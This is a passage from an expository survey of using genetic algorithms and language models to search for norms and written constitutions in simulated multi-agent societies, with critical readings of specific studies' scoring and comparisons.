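A single score makes it easy for a genetic algorithm to select which codes survive, but different failures can produce the same score. In Cleanup, a society with too few cleaners can earn the same total as one with too many, even though the two need opposite corrections. Gallego tested whether extra measures help. A language model wrote a program for all ten agents and revised it three times, given either the average reward alone or the reward plus efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the extra measures raised the total reward per step in Cleanup from 1.79 to 2.75 and equality from 0.13 to 0.54. They made almost no difference in Gathering, where the reward already showed what to fix.

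Each figure comes from only three runs of the search, but the explanation is plausible: too few cleaners lower sustainability, and too many lower equality. The model was still told to maximise reward, so the other measures served only to diagnose problems. An experimenter can therefore select on one measure while reporting several to the program that rewrites the rules.

The alternative is to keep the objectives separate during selection too. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) uses an evolutionary search that optimises several values at once, including those of different groups of agents. Such searches typically keep the Pareto front, which is the set of candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on all objectives. The search would keep both codes A and B, because B has the higher total and A has the higher minimum. It would discard a code with a total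 of 55 and a minimum of 8, because A beats it on both.

This can preserve compromises that a weighted sum would lose. Suppose a third code has a total of 66 and a minimum of 7. Neither A nor B beats it on both measures, yet no weighting of the measures ranks it first, because some mixture of A and B always does better. But the front grows quickly as objectives are added, and someone still has to choose a code from it.

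A threshold is often a reasonable compromise. The experimenter could reject any code that leaves an agent worse off than with no code, and then maximise the total among the rest. If each agent could get 10 points with no code, the threshold would reject code B despite its higher total. It would also reject a code that left one agent a single point worse off and doubled everyone else's payoff, so the experimenter should check which codes the threshold rejects before relying on it.

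## Searching for better rules with genetic algorithms

Once a simulated society has a score, a program can search for the moral code that produces the highest score. There are usually too many codes to test them all. A code that specifies only whether to share food in each of 18 situations has 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible versions, and testing each version takes several simulations. A genetic algorithm tests a small fraction of the codes and uses their scores to select which codes to test next.

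### The algorithm step by step

Daniel Villatoro and Jordi Sabater-Mir searched this space of 262,144 codes in *Norm Selection Through Simulation in a Resource-Gathering Society* (2007). A search of this kind works as follows:

1. Write each code as a string of 18 bits, one for each situation, with 1 for sharing and 0 for keeping.
2. Start with a population of 50 codes, normally random ones.
3. Give one code to every member of a society and let the society run. Do this in 10 simulations and average the results to get the code's score.
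4. Pick pairs of parents, favouring codes with high scores.
5. Recombine each pair, so that a child takes some bits from one parent and the rest from the other.
6. Mutate the children by flipping an occasional bit at random.
7. Replace the old population with the children and return to step 3. Stop after 20 generations.

The search tests 50 codes in each of 20 generations, or at most 1,000 different codes. At 10 runs per code, it needs at most about 10,000 runs, while testing every possible code 10 times would take 2.6 million runs.

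Montes and Sierra pick parents by tournament, which is one of several methods. The program draws two codes at random, and the one with the higher score becomes a parent. Sometimes it draws a mediocre code with a worse one, so the mediocre code becomes a parent, which keeps some variety in the population. Montes and Sierra also replace the worst children with unchanged copies of a few of the best codes, so that good codes aren't lost by chance during recombination.

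A smaller code with nine bits shows what recombination does. Three bits apply when the agent is starving, three when its supplies are normal and three when it has plenty. The program cuts both parents after the sixth bit and swaps the ends:

| | Starving | Normal | Plenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 gives only when it has plenty | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| Parent 2 gives only when its supplies are normal | 000 | 111 | 000 |
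| Child 1 gives unless it is starving | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| Child 2 never gives | 000 | 000 | 000 |

If sharing helps the society, the first child scores higher than either parent and the second soon disappears.

This works less well for rules that are useless on their own. In the public goods game, a code with only the duty to contribute, or only the fine, scores 60, the same as an empty code, so selection does not favor either rule until chance brings them together. Placing related rules next to each other on the string at least makes a cut less likely to separate them.

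### A test of every possible code

Villatoro and Sabater-Mir compared the results of their 2007 search with an egoist, a sharing and a random society. They also found that under some resource settings, a code made no difference. This is to be expected when food is so scarce that nobody has any to spare, or so plentiful that nobody needs help. A search under those settings still selects a code, but only because it had the luckiest runs.

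Some of the evolved rules looked odd but never took effect, because the environment overrode them. Selection can't act on a bit that changes nothing, so the bit ends up as 0 or 1 by chance, or because it was part of an otherwise successful code. An evolved rule therefore doesn't necessarily have moral meaning. To see which bits matter, a researcher can flip each bit of the winning code in turn and rerun the simulation.

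A year later, Villatoro and Sabater-Mir (2008), in *Categorizing Social Norms in a Simulated Resource Gathering Society*, tested every possible code instead of using a genetic algorithm. Nine situations allow only 512 codes, so they could run each one 20 times at each of two levels of food supply. This took 10,240 runs per level, about as many as the genetic search had needed for a space 512 times as large.

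The simulated society has 90 agents and is inspired by the Yámana, a people of southern Argentina who lived by gathering and shared large, rare finds such as a stranded whale. Each agent starts with 100 units of food, uses one per step and dies when it has none left. Occasionally an agent finds 250 units at once. When two agents meet, the code specifies whether each should give, depending on whether the giver and the receiver are starving (under 25 units), normal or have plenty (over 100). The score is the life expectancy of the median agent.

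At the lower level of supply, an agent has a 0.25% chance of a find at each step. It therefore finds 0.625 units per step on average but needs 1, so no code can keep every agent alive. Median life expectancy still varied with the code, from below 300 steps under the worst to above 400 under the best.

Under all of the top 32 codes, normal agents gave to agents with plenty, who never gave anything. Life expectancy differed more between agents than under any other group of codes. Part of the reason seems to be a quirk of the simulation. An agent that dies comes back with a fresh 100 units, so every death adds food to the society, and agents with plenty collect some of it. Villatoro and Sabater-Mir remark that these agents profit from others that keep dying and returning. A genetic algorithm using this score would have favoured the same codes, and an experimenter who looked only at the score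 would have judged them a success.

Other codes scored almost as high with smaller differences between agents. Villatoro and Sabater-Mir attribute this to empathy, because agents following these codes take the receiver's situation into account. Two of the more equal codes they list make this explanation doubtful. Under one, at the lower level of supply, agents should give only to those who already have plenty. Under the other, at the higher level, normal and rich agents should give nothing to anyone.

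The bits for starving agents did not affect whether a code was among the top 32, probably because, under the donation formula, a starving agent that donates gives away only 9% of its food, or at most 2.25 units.

With a 0.4% chance of finding food, agents found on average exactly the 1 unit per step they needed. The best codes now gave a median life expectancy of over 14,000 steps, and the same 32 codes ranked highest as before. The more equal codes were different from before, so at least part of the ranking depended on the food supply.

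In both studies the agents always obeyed the rules, so the scores measure how well a society would do if nobody broke them. Agents that learn would soon abandon a code that tells ordinary members to feed the rich. Obedience also made 10,000 runs practical, because no agent had to be trained.

### Rules that individual drivers would keep

Morales and colleagues avoid the problem of obedience by letting norms compete for individual followers. If a share $F$ of the cars in their traffic simulation hold a norm, its average payoff is $f$ and the average over all norms is $\bar f$, the share in the next generation is

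$$F' = F + F\,(f - \bar f).$$

Biologists use this equation, the replicator equation, for reproduction. Among rational agents it stands for imitation.

Suppose that half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. A car that never gives way earns 1 when it comes from the right and the other car stops. Otherwise it crashes and earns 0, so it averages 0.25. A car that gives way to the right gets the same 0.25 from encounters where it comes from the right. The other half of the time it comes from the left, stops and earns 0.7, which adds 0.35 for a total of 0.6. The average across all cars is 0.425, so the share that give way to the right rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.425), or about 59%.

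In 1,000 simulations the program found 64 kinds of conflict and took 54 rounds on average to settle, each of 200 time steps. Where one car had to stop, the cars settled on giving way to the right in 49% of cases and to the left in 51%. Which side they chose was arbitrary, as one would expect of a convention. Where both had to stop, or where a car was stuck in a queue, they always learned to do so. The exception was keeping a safe distance from a moving car in front. In about 10% of cases the cars settled on driving on, because the car ahead often kept moving and the risk paid off. (A table in the paper swaps this figure with the 90% who stopped, but the collision rates fit the text.)

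Morales and colleagues then changed the payoff for stopping safely, while a crash still paid 0 and driving on safely paid 1:

| Payoff for stopping | Collisions avoided | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Never gave way |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Up to 80% | Gave way more often as the payoff rose |
| 0.7 or 0.8 | Up to 93% | Always gave way where they should, except sometimes to a moving car in front |
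| 1 | All | Stood still indefinitely |

The last row shows the risk of scoring a traffic code by accidents alone. It also shows how much the drivers' preferences determine the result, since the search method was the same in every row.

To test whether the norms would last, the researchers started 100 simulations with all cars following an evolved set of norms and introduced cars with random alternative norms in every round. After 400 rounds, the evolved set still prevailed in every simulation.

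This stability limits the method to norms that suit the individuals who follow them. If drivers don't mind crashing, for example, the method can't produce a norm that prevents crashes. Morales and colleagues planned to add sanctions for this reason.

### Rules that evolve inside each agent

A genetic algorithm can also run inside every agent. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) simulates people who receive phone calls in homes, meetings, parties, a library and an emergency room. Each person has an agent that decides whether to let the phone ring. Callers want an answer, while people nearby may want quiet and can sanction the agent.

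An agent holds up to 30 rules, such as "if the call is urgent and the caller is a friend, ring". Reinforcement learning estimates what each rule is worth. After a reward $r$, every rule that supported the chosen action corrects its predicted reward $p$:

$$p \leftarrow p + 0.1\,(r - p).$$

The genetic algorithm creates new rules. It takes a random 30% of the rules behind the chosen action, selects the two fittest as parents, and combines their conditions. Mutation then adds or removes a condition. Removing one may turn the rule about urgent calls from friends into a rule about all urgent calls. A rule's fitness depends on how accurately it predicts the reward, not on how large the reward is. A rule that accurately predicts a low reward for ringing is worth keeping because it helps the agent decide not to ring.

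In one version, agents also explain themselves. An agent that lets the phone ring in a meeting may cite "ring for urgent calls". A neighbour's agent then considers the cited rules that it follows too, and withholds the sanction if it would now have made the same choice. The researchers measured cohesion, the share of actions that the people affected saw as complying with the norms, over eight runs of 10,000 steps:

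| What agents care about | Fixed rules | Evolving rules | Evolving rules and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's payoff equally | 27% | 56% | 89% |
| Only their own payoff | 27% | 49% | 68% |
| Only others' payoffs | 27% | 70% | 77% |
| A mixture of the three | 27% | 58% | 78% |

Evolving rules clearly did better than fixed ones, but agents with fixed rules were a weak comparison because they acted at random whenever two rules conflicted. The benefit of explanations is harder to judge because some of the improvement was built into the payoffs. When a phone rings in a library, the neighbour normally loses 1 point, but gains 1 point if they accept the explanation.

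The rules that emerged also raise doubts. Among agents that weighed everyone's payoff equally, those without explanations learned several cautious rules, such as ringing for urgent calls or in the emergency room. With explanations, over 90% adopted the rule "always ring". Some of the 89% cohesion may exist only because neighbours had stopped objecting to noise. In the selfish society, agents rang for urgent calls and ignored casual calls from strangers, with or without explanations.

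### Tuning the numbers in a rule

A designer may know what kind of rule is needed but not how strict to make it. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) uses a genetic algorithm to set the numbers in a tax code. The simulated society has 200 agents, divided by wealth into five equal groups. Everyone pays tax except ten evaders, whom the authorities sometimes catch and fine. The tax fund grows by 5% and goes back to the agents. The algorithm sets 12 numbers: a tax rate for each group, each group's share of the fund, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%) and the fine.

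Swapping bits makes little sense for tax rates, so the program blends them. If the parents tax a group at 20% and 40%, the child's rate is a random value between the two or slightly outside that range. Allowing values outside the range helps keep the rates from gradually crowding towards the middle, and it also replaces mutation.

Montes and Sierra ran the search twice, once for equality and once for fairness. The equality score was higher when the Gini coefficient was lower after ten rounds of tax. The fairness score was higher when more evaders ended up in the poorest group. Both scores range from −1 to 1.

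| | Code tuned for equality | Code tuned for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% |
| Extra fine | 61% | 56% |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 |

The first search lowered the Gini coefficient from about 0.33 at the start to about 0.025. But only 36% of evaders were in the poorest group at the end, and some had become much richer than honest taxpayers.

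The second search found a code that puts about 96% of evaders in the poorest group without harsher fines or better detection. The code taxes the top groups heavily, since evaders who escape detection rise into them, and sends most of the money to the middle. The poorest group pays almost nothing and gets almost nothing back, so anyone who lands there, evader or not, stays there. The group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so a code tuned for fairness leaves at least 30 honest agents in permanent poverty, because the formula measured only where the evaders ended up.

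This code would have been very hard to predict from the formula, and it is easy to spot only because the result is a short list of numbers. Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) tune norms of this type for several values at once, which would at least have revealed the conflict between the two scores during the search.

### Selection between individuals and between groups

The same society can evolve in opposite directions depending on what the program copies. For example, two groups of six might play the public goods game. The first has five contributors and one free-rider, and the second has one contributor and five free-riders. The first group earns 85 tokens and the second earns 65.

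If individuals reproduce in proportion to their tokens, free-riding spreads. The six contributors earn 65 tokens in total and the six free-riders earn 85, so the contributors' share of the population falls from 50% to 43%. If the program instead copies the richer group and discards the poorer one, the contributors' share rises to 83%, even though everyone's behaviour and payoffs are the same in both cases.

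Hutchins's outer loop selects between groups, because a code's survival depends on how a whole society fares. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested selection between groups and between individuals on learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest. They evolved the agents' motives rather than a code. Each agent had a small neural network that calculated an extra reward for it from the rewards all five players had recently received. Older rewards counted for less, so an apple from 100 steps ago had 8% of the weight of a new one.

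The agents learned their behaviour by reinforcement learning while evolution changed the reward networks. The researchers compared several arrangements:

- **No reward network.** Agents earned nothing in Cleanup and a total of about 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets by picking everything as fast as it can.
- **Each agent has its own network, with random partners.** Cleanup did not improve and Harvest improved only moderately. An agent whose network made it clean the river ate fewer apples, so its network was copied less often.
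- **Each agent has its own network, and cooperators play with cooperators.** Rewards were high in both games. Sorting the agents without giving them reward networks achieved nothing.
- **All players in a game share one network, with random partners.** The program scored the network by the group's total reward. The groups did as well as the sorted ones, and as well as those with the aversion to inequality that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand.

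Sorting requires a reliable signal of who cooperates. In Cleanup, the program counted how long each agent had cleaned, which no agent in a real society could look up. A shared network does not need such a signal, but it does require agents to know exactly how much reward everyone else has received. Wang and colleagues compare the shared network to a cultural norm that spreads when the groups that hold it prosper.

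The evolved networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup, agents came to find it rewarding when others were rewarded. In Harvest, the networks combined two opposing terms, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a check on agents that take too many apples. A designer who chose one form of altruism for both games would probably have chosen the wrong form for at least one of them.

However, group selection need not produce generosity. *Cultural Group Selection of Sustainable Institutions* models groups with visible markers that form and dissolve while their norms about production and property evolve. Populations often collapse, and those that last do so because their norms reserve a resource for one group or one owner. These norms arise because groups that hold them outlast the others.

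The designs differ in what they select and in how much freedom they leave the agents:

| Work | What competes | What counts as success | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villatoro and Sabater-Mir | Codes for a whole society | Long life for the median agent | Obey |
| Montes and Sierra | Tax codes for a whole society | Equality or fairness at the end | Pay or evade, as programmed |
| Morales and colleagues | Norms held by individual cars | Payoff to the cars that hold them | Adopt norms that do well |
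| Agrawal and colleagues | Rules inside one agent | Accurate prediction of reward | Learn |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward networks shared by a group | The group's total reward | Learn |

None of these studies quite matches the search Hutchins proposed, which would select explicit codes by group outcome while selfish learners looked for ways around them. The closest is Yaman and colleagues' small search over payments between occupations, but their program applied the payments automatically.

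### The cost of retraining learners

The computation required is probably the main reason. Montes and Sierra scored each tax code on 500 runs of 10 rounds, which is 5,000 rounds of simple arithmetic. Wang and colleagues trained their agents for 150 million steps. Training a new society that long for each of 1,000 codes would take 150 billion steps, not counting repeat runs to average out chance.

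Wang and colleagues avoided this by running evolution and learning together. A population of 50 agents played in 500 copies of the game at once. When evolution replaced an agent, the new one inherited the trained policy of a successful agent instead of starting from nothing. A new variant had to play for 4 million steps before selection applied to it, so that its score reflected enough games. At that rate, 1,000 variants take 4 billion steps, less than a thirtieth of the number needed for full training.

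Inheriting trained agents can make a flawed moral code look good. Suppose a mutation deletes the rule against blocking doorways. Agents trained under the rule have never learned to block doorways, so at first the shorter code seems just as good. It may spread through the population of codes before any agent learns to block doorways. The experimenter should therefore train new agents from scratch under the best codes, and for much longer than the search allowed.

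The program can also reduce computation by stopping poor candidates early. If it trains 48 codes for a tenth of the full time and continues with only the best 12, it does about a third of the work of training all 48 in full. But early scores can mislead. In Commons Harvest, rules would have seemed unnecessary if training had stopped before the agents learned to strip the map.

Testing each code first on agents that can't break it takes even less compute, but this can only rule out bad codes. Finally, the experimenter can train agents under many different codes, including the current code in what they observe, so that they can respond to a new one without retraining. Language-model agents can nearly do this already, since they can read a rule they have never seen. But either kind of agent may miss loopholes in an unfamiliar code, so a search that relies on them has to check how well they find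 them.

### When another method is better

Genetic algorithms are useful when little is known about a problem, because they need only a score for each candidate. When more is known, other methods can be faster or more reliable.

If every norm has a known value and the values add up, no simulation is necessary. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* represents each norm by a variable that is 1 if the norm is in the code and 0 if not, adds constraints for norms that can't coexist, and gives the problem to a standard solver. In one small example with five norms of equal value, four pairs are tied for best. Unlike a genetic algorithm, the solver guarantees an optimum. But the values of norms rarely add up this way, as the duty to contribute and its fine show.

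If the code's structure is fixed and only its numbers can change, the experimenter might estimate the gradient, which is how the score responds to a small change in each number, and then move all the numbers in the direction that improves the score. With many numbers and a smooth score, this usually takes far fewer trials than recombining codes at random. Montes and Sierra decided against it because the gradient is generally hard to compute for a simulated society. Without a formula, estimating the gradient for their 12 numbers would take 13 evaluations per step, each with its own random error.

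Gradient methods also require a smooth score, and penalties often make it jump. In the public goods game with a 50% detection rate, the fine has to exceed 15 tokens to deter free-riding, so a group of selfish players earns 60 tokens whether the fine is 10 or 11. The gradient there is zero, even though a fine of 16 would raise the total to 90. A genetic algorithm can reach 16 with one lucky mutation. When players differ in their temptations, or in how well they have learned, the score changes more gradually with the fine and gradients work better.

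Reinforcement learning suits the outer loop when the rule should change with conditions, such as a harvest quota that falls when food runs low. A planner sets the quota as its action, receives the group's outcome as its reward, and can learn from every adjustment instead of from one score per society. The AI Economist uses such a planner to set taxes. However, the planner's policy is usually a neural network, so it doesn't produce a code that anyone can read. The planner also adds another learner to an environment that is already unstable for every other agent.

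A genetic algorithm remains a sensible default for finding explicit rules that people can inspect, although a language model can now propose changes to the rules in place of random mutation. Genetic algorithms also combine well with gradient methods, with the genetic algorithm choosing which rules to include and the gradient method setting their fines and quotas.

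## Evolving written constitutions, and letting agents write their own

A language model can read a rule and an account of how a society fared under it, then propose a better one, whereas a genetic algorithm changes rules without any information about what they mean. In 2026 researchers used language models in this way to evolve constitutions. They also ran societies in which the agents proposed rules and voted on them, which now allows a comparison of the two approaches.

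### A language model in place of random mutation

The building game behind the Stability Score comes from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. In the game, two teams of three agents live on a 6 by 6 grid, and each agent sees only the squares around it. An agent takes one action per turn: move, gather, deposit, give something away, send a message, rest, steal (which works 40% of the time) or attack (which kills 25% of the time). Every ten turns, the Overseer removes the smallest contributor.

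All six agents share a constitution whose rules have an order of priority. The search revises it like this:

1. The program picks a parent constitution, usually one with a high score but in 10% of cases a random one.
2. It sends the parent to a language model, along with its Stability Score, productivity and conflict rate. The prompt asks whether the rules are specific enough, whether their order is right and whether agents are wasting turns.
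3. The model returns a revised constitution.
4. Six agents play two games under the new rules, and the program averages the scores.
5. The program files the constitution in a grid by number of rules and score. A newcomer takes a cell if the cell is empty or if it beats the constitution already there.

Three populations of ten constitutions each, called islands, evolve in parallel for 30 iterations. Every five iterations, each island sends its two best constitutions to the next island, so a good rule can spread without making all three populations alike right away.

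Each island produces one new constitution per iteration, so a full search tests about 90 constitutions in 180 games and costs $50 to $100 in fees. Villatoro and Sabater-Mir's genetic search over sharing rules needed up to 10,000 runs. The newer search needs fewer because agents can follow a new rule as soon as they read it, with no training, and because the model that rewrites the rules is given some information about what went wrong. Kumar and colleagues took the idea from program search, where systems such as FunSearch use a language model to rewrite code and keep the versions that score best.

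The model's temperature, which sets how random its output is, acts as a mutation rate. The search stagnated at 0.3 and destroyed good constitutions at 1.5, so the main runs used 1.0. A language model also bases its proposals on human writing, which probably helps it find sensible rules quickly and makes it less likely to try strange ones.

### Seven rules and a quiet society

The search started from an adversarial constitution, under which agents attack the other team, hoard materials and put their own survival first. The best score rose from 0 to 0.254 by iteration 11, 0.517 by iteration 18 and 0.577 by iteration 23. Kumar and colleagues then compared the winner with three other constitutions, using ten runs of each:

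| Constitution | Score | Productive actions | Messages and gifts | Attacks and thefts | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0 | 37.5% | 10.2% | 33.6% | 18.7% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 24.8% | 62.2% | 0% | 13.0% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus in one attempt | 0.332 | 36.7% | 54.7% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 84.1% | 0.9% | 0% | 15.0% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules, in order of priority:

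1. If you are carrying something your team needs, deposit it before doing anything else.
2. Keep your total deposits above those of your lowest teammate.
3. If you have nothing to deposit and are standing on a needed resource, gather it.
4. Move towards whatever your team is shortest of, and avoid squares a teammate is heading for.
5. Give surplus materials to nearby teammates.
6. Broadcast a message only if you find a square with at least two units of a needed resource.
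7. Do not attack or steal unless someone has attacked you on the same turn.

The most surprising result is that messages fell from 62.2% to 0.9% of actions. Agents under the helpful, harmless and honest constitution kept announcing where they were going. One agent carrying wood reasoned that honesty required it to share information, so it used its turn to broadcast instead of depositing the wood. Kumar and colleagues argue that agents with the same precise rules have little to discuss, because each can predict what the others will do. In one complete game under the evolved rules, the agents sent three messages, all about the same pile of stone.

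Silence explains less of the improvement than it appears to from the final figures. At iteration 18 the best constitution already scored 0.517, although its agents still spent 25% of their actions on messages and gifts. A separate search with a single island reached 0.536 with 17% of actions spent that way. Most of the gain came from getting agents to gather and deposit, and the near-total silence came with only the last 0.06 points. Talking also interferes with work more than usual in this world, because each message uses up the sender's turn. If agents could talk and work on the same turn, there would be much less reason to expect a search to suppress conversation.

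The fifth rule seems to have had almost no effect. Gifts and messages together average fewer than two per game, so agents can rarely have shared a surplus. The rule may have survived without helping, like the unused bits in older genetic searches.

### Weak points in the comparison

The gap between 0.249 and 0.556 is far too large to be chance, but the evolved constitution had advantages that the others lacked.

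The hand-written constitution consists of three general principles from people who weren't trying to win this game. Someone who knew how the score worked would surely have included a rule about depositing materials. The constitution Claude wrote is meant to address this, and Kumar and colleagues state that Claude had full knowledge of the objective. But in the prompt in their appendix, they describe the game without giving the score formula, and they tell Claude that "there is no explicit winner" and that the projects may or may not be finished. Claude then had one attempt, while the search tested about 90 constitutions and passed the results back to the model each time. A fairer test would give Claude the formula and the same number of attempts, with and without feedback.

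The claim that the search found cooperative norms without guidance is also too strong. The score subtracts points for attacks and thefts, and every mutation prompt reports the conflict rate. This scoring is reflected in the evolved text, where the seventh rule includes the explanation that "minimizing conflict protects score". The search did find a way to build faster, but the scoring formula already rewarded peace.

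The study also used only one small world and one language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which both played the agents and rewrote the rules. The final ten runs included two from the search, but this matters less because the lowest of the ten scores was 0.550.

There is little evidence that searching with several islands works better than searching with one. Three searches with one island reached 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, and the third got stuck with agents that broadcast constantly. Two searches with three islands reached 0.577 and 0.530, but three islands test three times as many constitutions per iteration. The search that reached 0.530 stopped after 11 iterations, when it had tested about as many constitutions as a single island does in 30. It did no better than the best single-island search. An early attempt with five islands and heavy migration settled too soon on poor rules.

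The published description also conflicts with the reported results. Three agents gathering one unit each per turn can collect at most 120 units in a 40-turn game, fewer than the 150 that a team's building needs. Yet average completion under the evolved constitution was 91%. The simulation that was run must differ from the description, so the exact figures are hard to interpret.

Two games per constitution are probably too few for a reliable search. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, the same group ran searches on a larger grid for a constitution meant only to suppress a rival faction. The search lost its early progress with two games per evaluation, but kept a strong constitution for all 30 generations with five.

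These objections leave a fairly modest result. In a known world with a clear objective, precise instructions in a strict order work much better than general principles, and a language model can find such instructions with few resources. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether searching for rules from outside is better than letting the agents work out their own.

### Evolution against deliberation

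Hershraj Niranjani and two colleagues made that comparison in *Internal vs. External*. Groups of six language-model agents played in one of three environments, with an evolved constitution, rules they wrote themselves, or no constitution. The evolved constitution was in force from the first turn and never changed. Groups that wrote their own rules started with none. Every ten turns, each of their agents could propose up to two amendments, and an amendment passed if more agents voted for it than against. The researchers had switched off the debate stage, so the agents voted straight after the proposals.

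The environments were:

- **Grid world.** The building game again, but for 80 turns, and agents could send a message and do something else on the same turn.
- **Public goods game.** The same six-player game as before, with a multiplier of 1.5 and punishment at the same price, for 40 rounds.
- **Trading.** Each agent had a private stock of goods and a private list of goods it wanted, and could get them only by exchange with another agent.

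The Overseer was present in all three. In the public goods game, it removed the poorest player every ten rounds, which made matters worse for cooperators, because players who contribute more than the others end up poorer. In the grid world, it removed an agent every ten turns, so all six were dead by turn 60 in every run.

The average scores over ten runs were:

| | No constitution | Deliberation | Evolution |
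|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods game | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

Evolution clearly beat deliberation in the first two environments. Deliberation beat having no constitution in the public goods game, but its lead in the grid world could easily be chance (p = 0.18). None of the differences in trading was significant. Whether a trade is worth accepting depends on what the two agents have and want, which can't be decided by a general rule. The evolved trading rules amounted to advice such as accepting fair offers and not promising goods one doesn't have.

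Several features of the design favoured evolution. The model that rewrote the constitutions received the full score formula, while deliberating agents received only a summary of how their game was going. Niranjani and colleagues also report choosing the evolved constitution with the highest average over the same ten seeds they used for the comparison, whereas the comparison included every deliberating group. The grid-world constitution has the same seven rules as the one from February, almost word for word. The paper presents it as the product of a new search from a blank page, but two separate searches are unlikely to produce such similar wording.

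Deliberating groups also had no rules for the first ten rounds. In the public goods game, those rounds account for a third of all turns, because no agent has been removed yet. Groups with the evolved constitution reached a productivity of 0.74, and deliberating groups only 0.56. A group that played like one without a constitution for ten rounds and like one with the evolved constitution afterwards would have reached about 0.66. The late start therefore explains less than half of the gap, and the rest reflects weaker rules or weaker compliance.

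### The reversal when contributing wastes tokens

Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier without changing the evolved constitution, which requires every player to contribute all 10 tokens each round. At 0.75, where contributing wastes tokens, the evolved constitution went from best to worst. It scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for deliberation and 0.513 for no constitution.

These scores need some care, because the yardstick moves. Productivity in this game is the players' average wealth divided by what a player would earn over 40 rounds if everybody always contributed everything. That amount is 600 tokens at a multiplier of 1.5 but only 300 at 0.75. A group that contributes everything therefore gets the same productivity at any multiplier, however poor it becomes. (The figure is 0.75 and not 1, because the average includes players whom the Overseer removed partway. A player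 takes part in 30 of the 40 rounds on average.)

Multiplying each group's productivity by the yardstick gives its average wealth in tokens:

| Multiplier | If all keep everything | If all contribute everything | No constitution | Deliberation | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 300 | 450 | 284 | 338 | 444 |
| 1.0 | 300 | 300 | 261 | 292 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 225 | 251 | 263 | 226 |

The ranking reversed at 0.75. Players under the evolved constitution obeyed a rule that had become harmful, so they ended up with 37 fewer tokens than players who wrote their own rules.

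Scores are misleading when compared between multipliers. When cooperation became useless, the evolved constitution's score rose slightly, from 0.470 to 0.477, even though its followers lost half their wealth. The score with no constitution rose much more, from 0.332 to 0.513, although those agents also became poorer.

Lowering the multiplier changes whether the group gains from contributions, and a good constitution has to follow the group's interest. Selfish players' incentive to withhold does not reverse, because they already profit from withholding at a multiplier of 1.5.

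The experiment shows that an evolved rule can go out of date, but it doesn't show that evolution can't adapt to the new conditions. A fresh search at 0.75 would probably have dropped the duty to contribute within a few iterations, but nobody ran one. Deliberation didn't completely solve the problem either, since all three kinds of group finished below the 300 tokens they could have had by keeping what they were given.

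### The missing punishment rule

The evolved constitution for the public goods game has three rules: contribute 10 tokens, spend 1 token to punish a player who contributed less in the previous round, and announce each round that you will contribute fully. If all five other players punish a free-rider, it loses 15 tokens, twice what it gained by free-riding.

None of the 30 deliberating groups adopted a rule of this kind. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that much of evolution's advantage comes from self-governing groups being reluctant to punish their own members, but the evidence doesn't fit that explanation very well.

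Deliberating agents were quite willing to write penalties. In 29 of the 30 runs they adopted some kind of administrative penalty, such as a 5% cut for low contributors. Their mistake was to write as if an authority existed to collect it. No program in the simulation read their rules, so the penalties never took effect. (Only the public goods game has an action for punishing others, so the other 20 runs gave agents little opportunity to propose one.)

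Agents with no constitution also punished each other without being told to. When the multiplier is exactly 1, contributing neither creates nor destroys tokens, so under the rules of the game only punishment can bring the average below 300. Players without a constitution averaged 261, so they must have lost about 13% of their wealth through punishment. The appendix lists conflict as zero in all these runs, but the published scores are lower than productivity and survival alone would give, and the gap is roughly what this much punishment would subtract.

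Under the evolved constitution, by contrast, agents almost never punished each other, because nearly everyone contributed 10 tokens as instructed. The threat of punishment may have kept them contributing. It is just as possible that they simply obeyed the instruction to contribute, as language models often do, and would have done equally well without the punishment rule. Niranjani and colleagues could easily have checked this by testing the constitution without that rule, but they didn't.

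The search also had some help finding the rule. Its instructions described free-riding as each player's best response, and a second prompt included questions about whether candidate rules resisted free-riding and used punishment strategically. The deliberating agents were prompted to look for gaps in the constitution and think about why players were being eliminated.

Deliberation might therefore do much better if agents knew which rules the simulation could carry out, or if the rules they passed took effect automatically.

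### Laws that agents write in Python

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) built a society with automatic laws. Five agents share the fishery from *Cooperate or Collapse* for up to 12 rounds. The remaining fish double after each harvest, up to the lake's capacity, so the group can safely take half the fish from a full lake. Each agent needs 7 fish per round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short.

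Lawmaking follows the harvest:

1. The agents discuss the state of the lake in ordinary language.
2. Each may propose one law as a Python function, which can change catch limits, penalties, savings, the common treasury and who remains in the group.
3. A sandbox, which is a sealed copy of the world, runs the law. If the law creates fish from nothing or breaks another basic constraint, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to repair it.
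4. The agents see a one-sentence summary of each valid law and a list of its immediate effects, and vote.
5. A law with a majority takes effect at once and runs again every round until the agents change or repeal it.

Here is a simple law in this format:

```python
def equal_quota(world):
    members = [m for m in world.agents if m.active]
    for m in members:
        m.catch_cap = world.capacity / 2 / len(members)
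    return world
```

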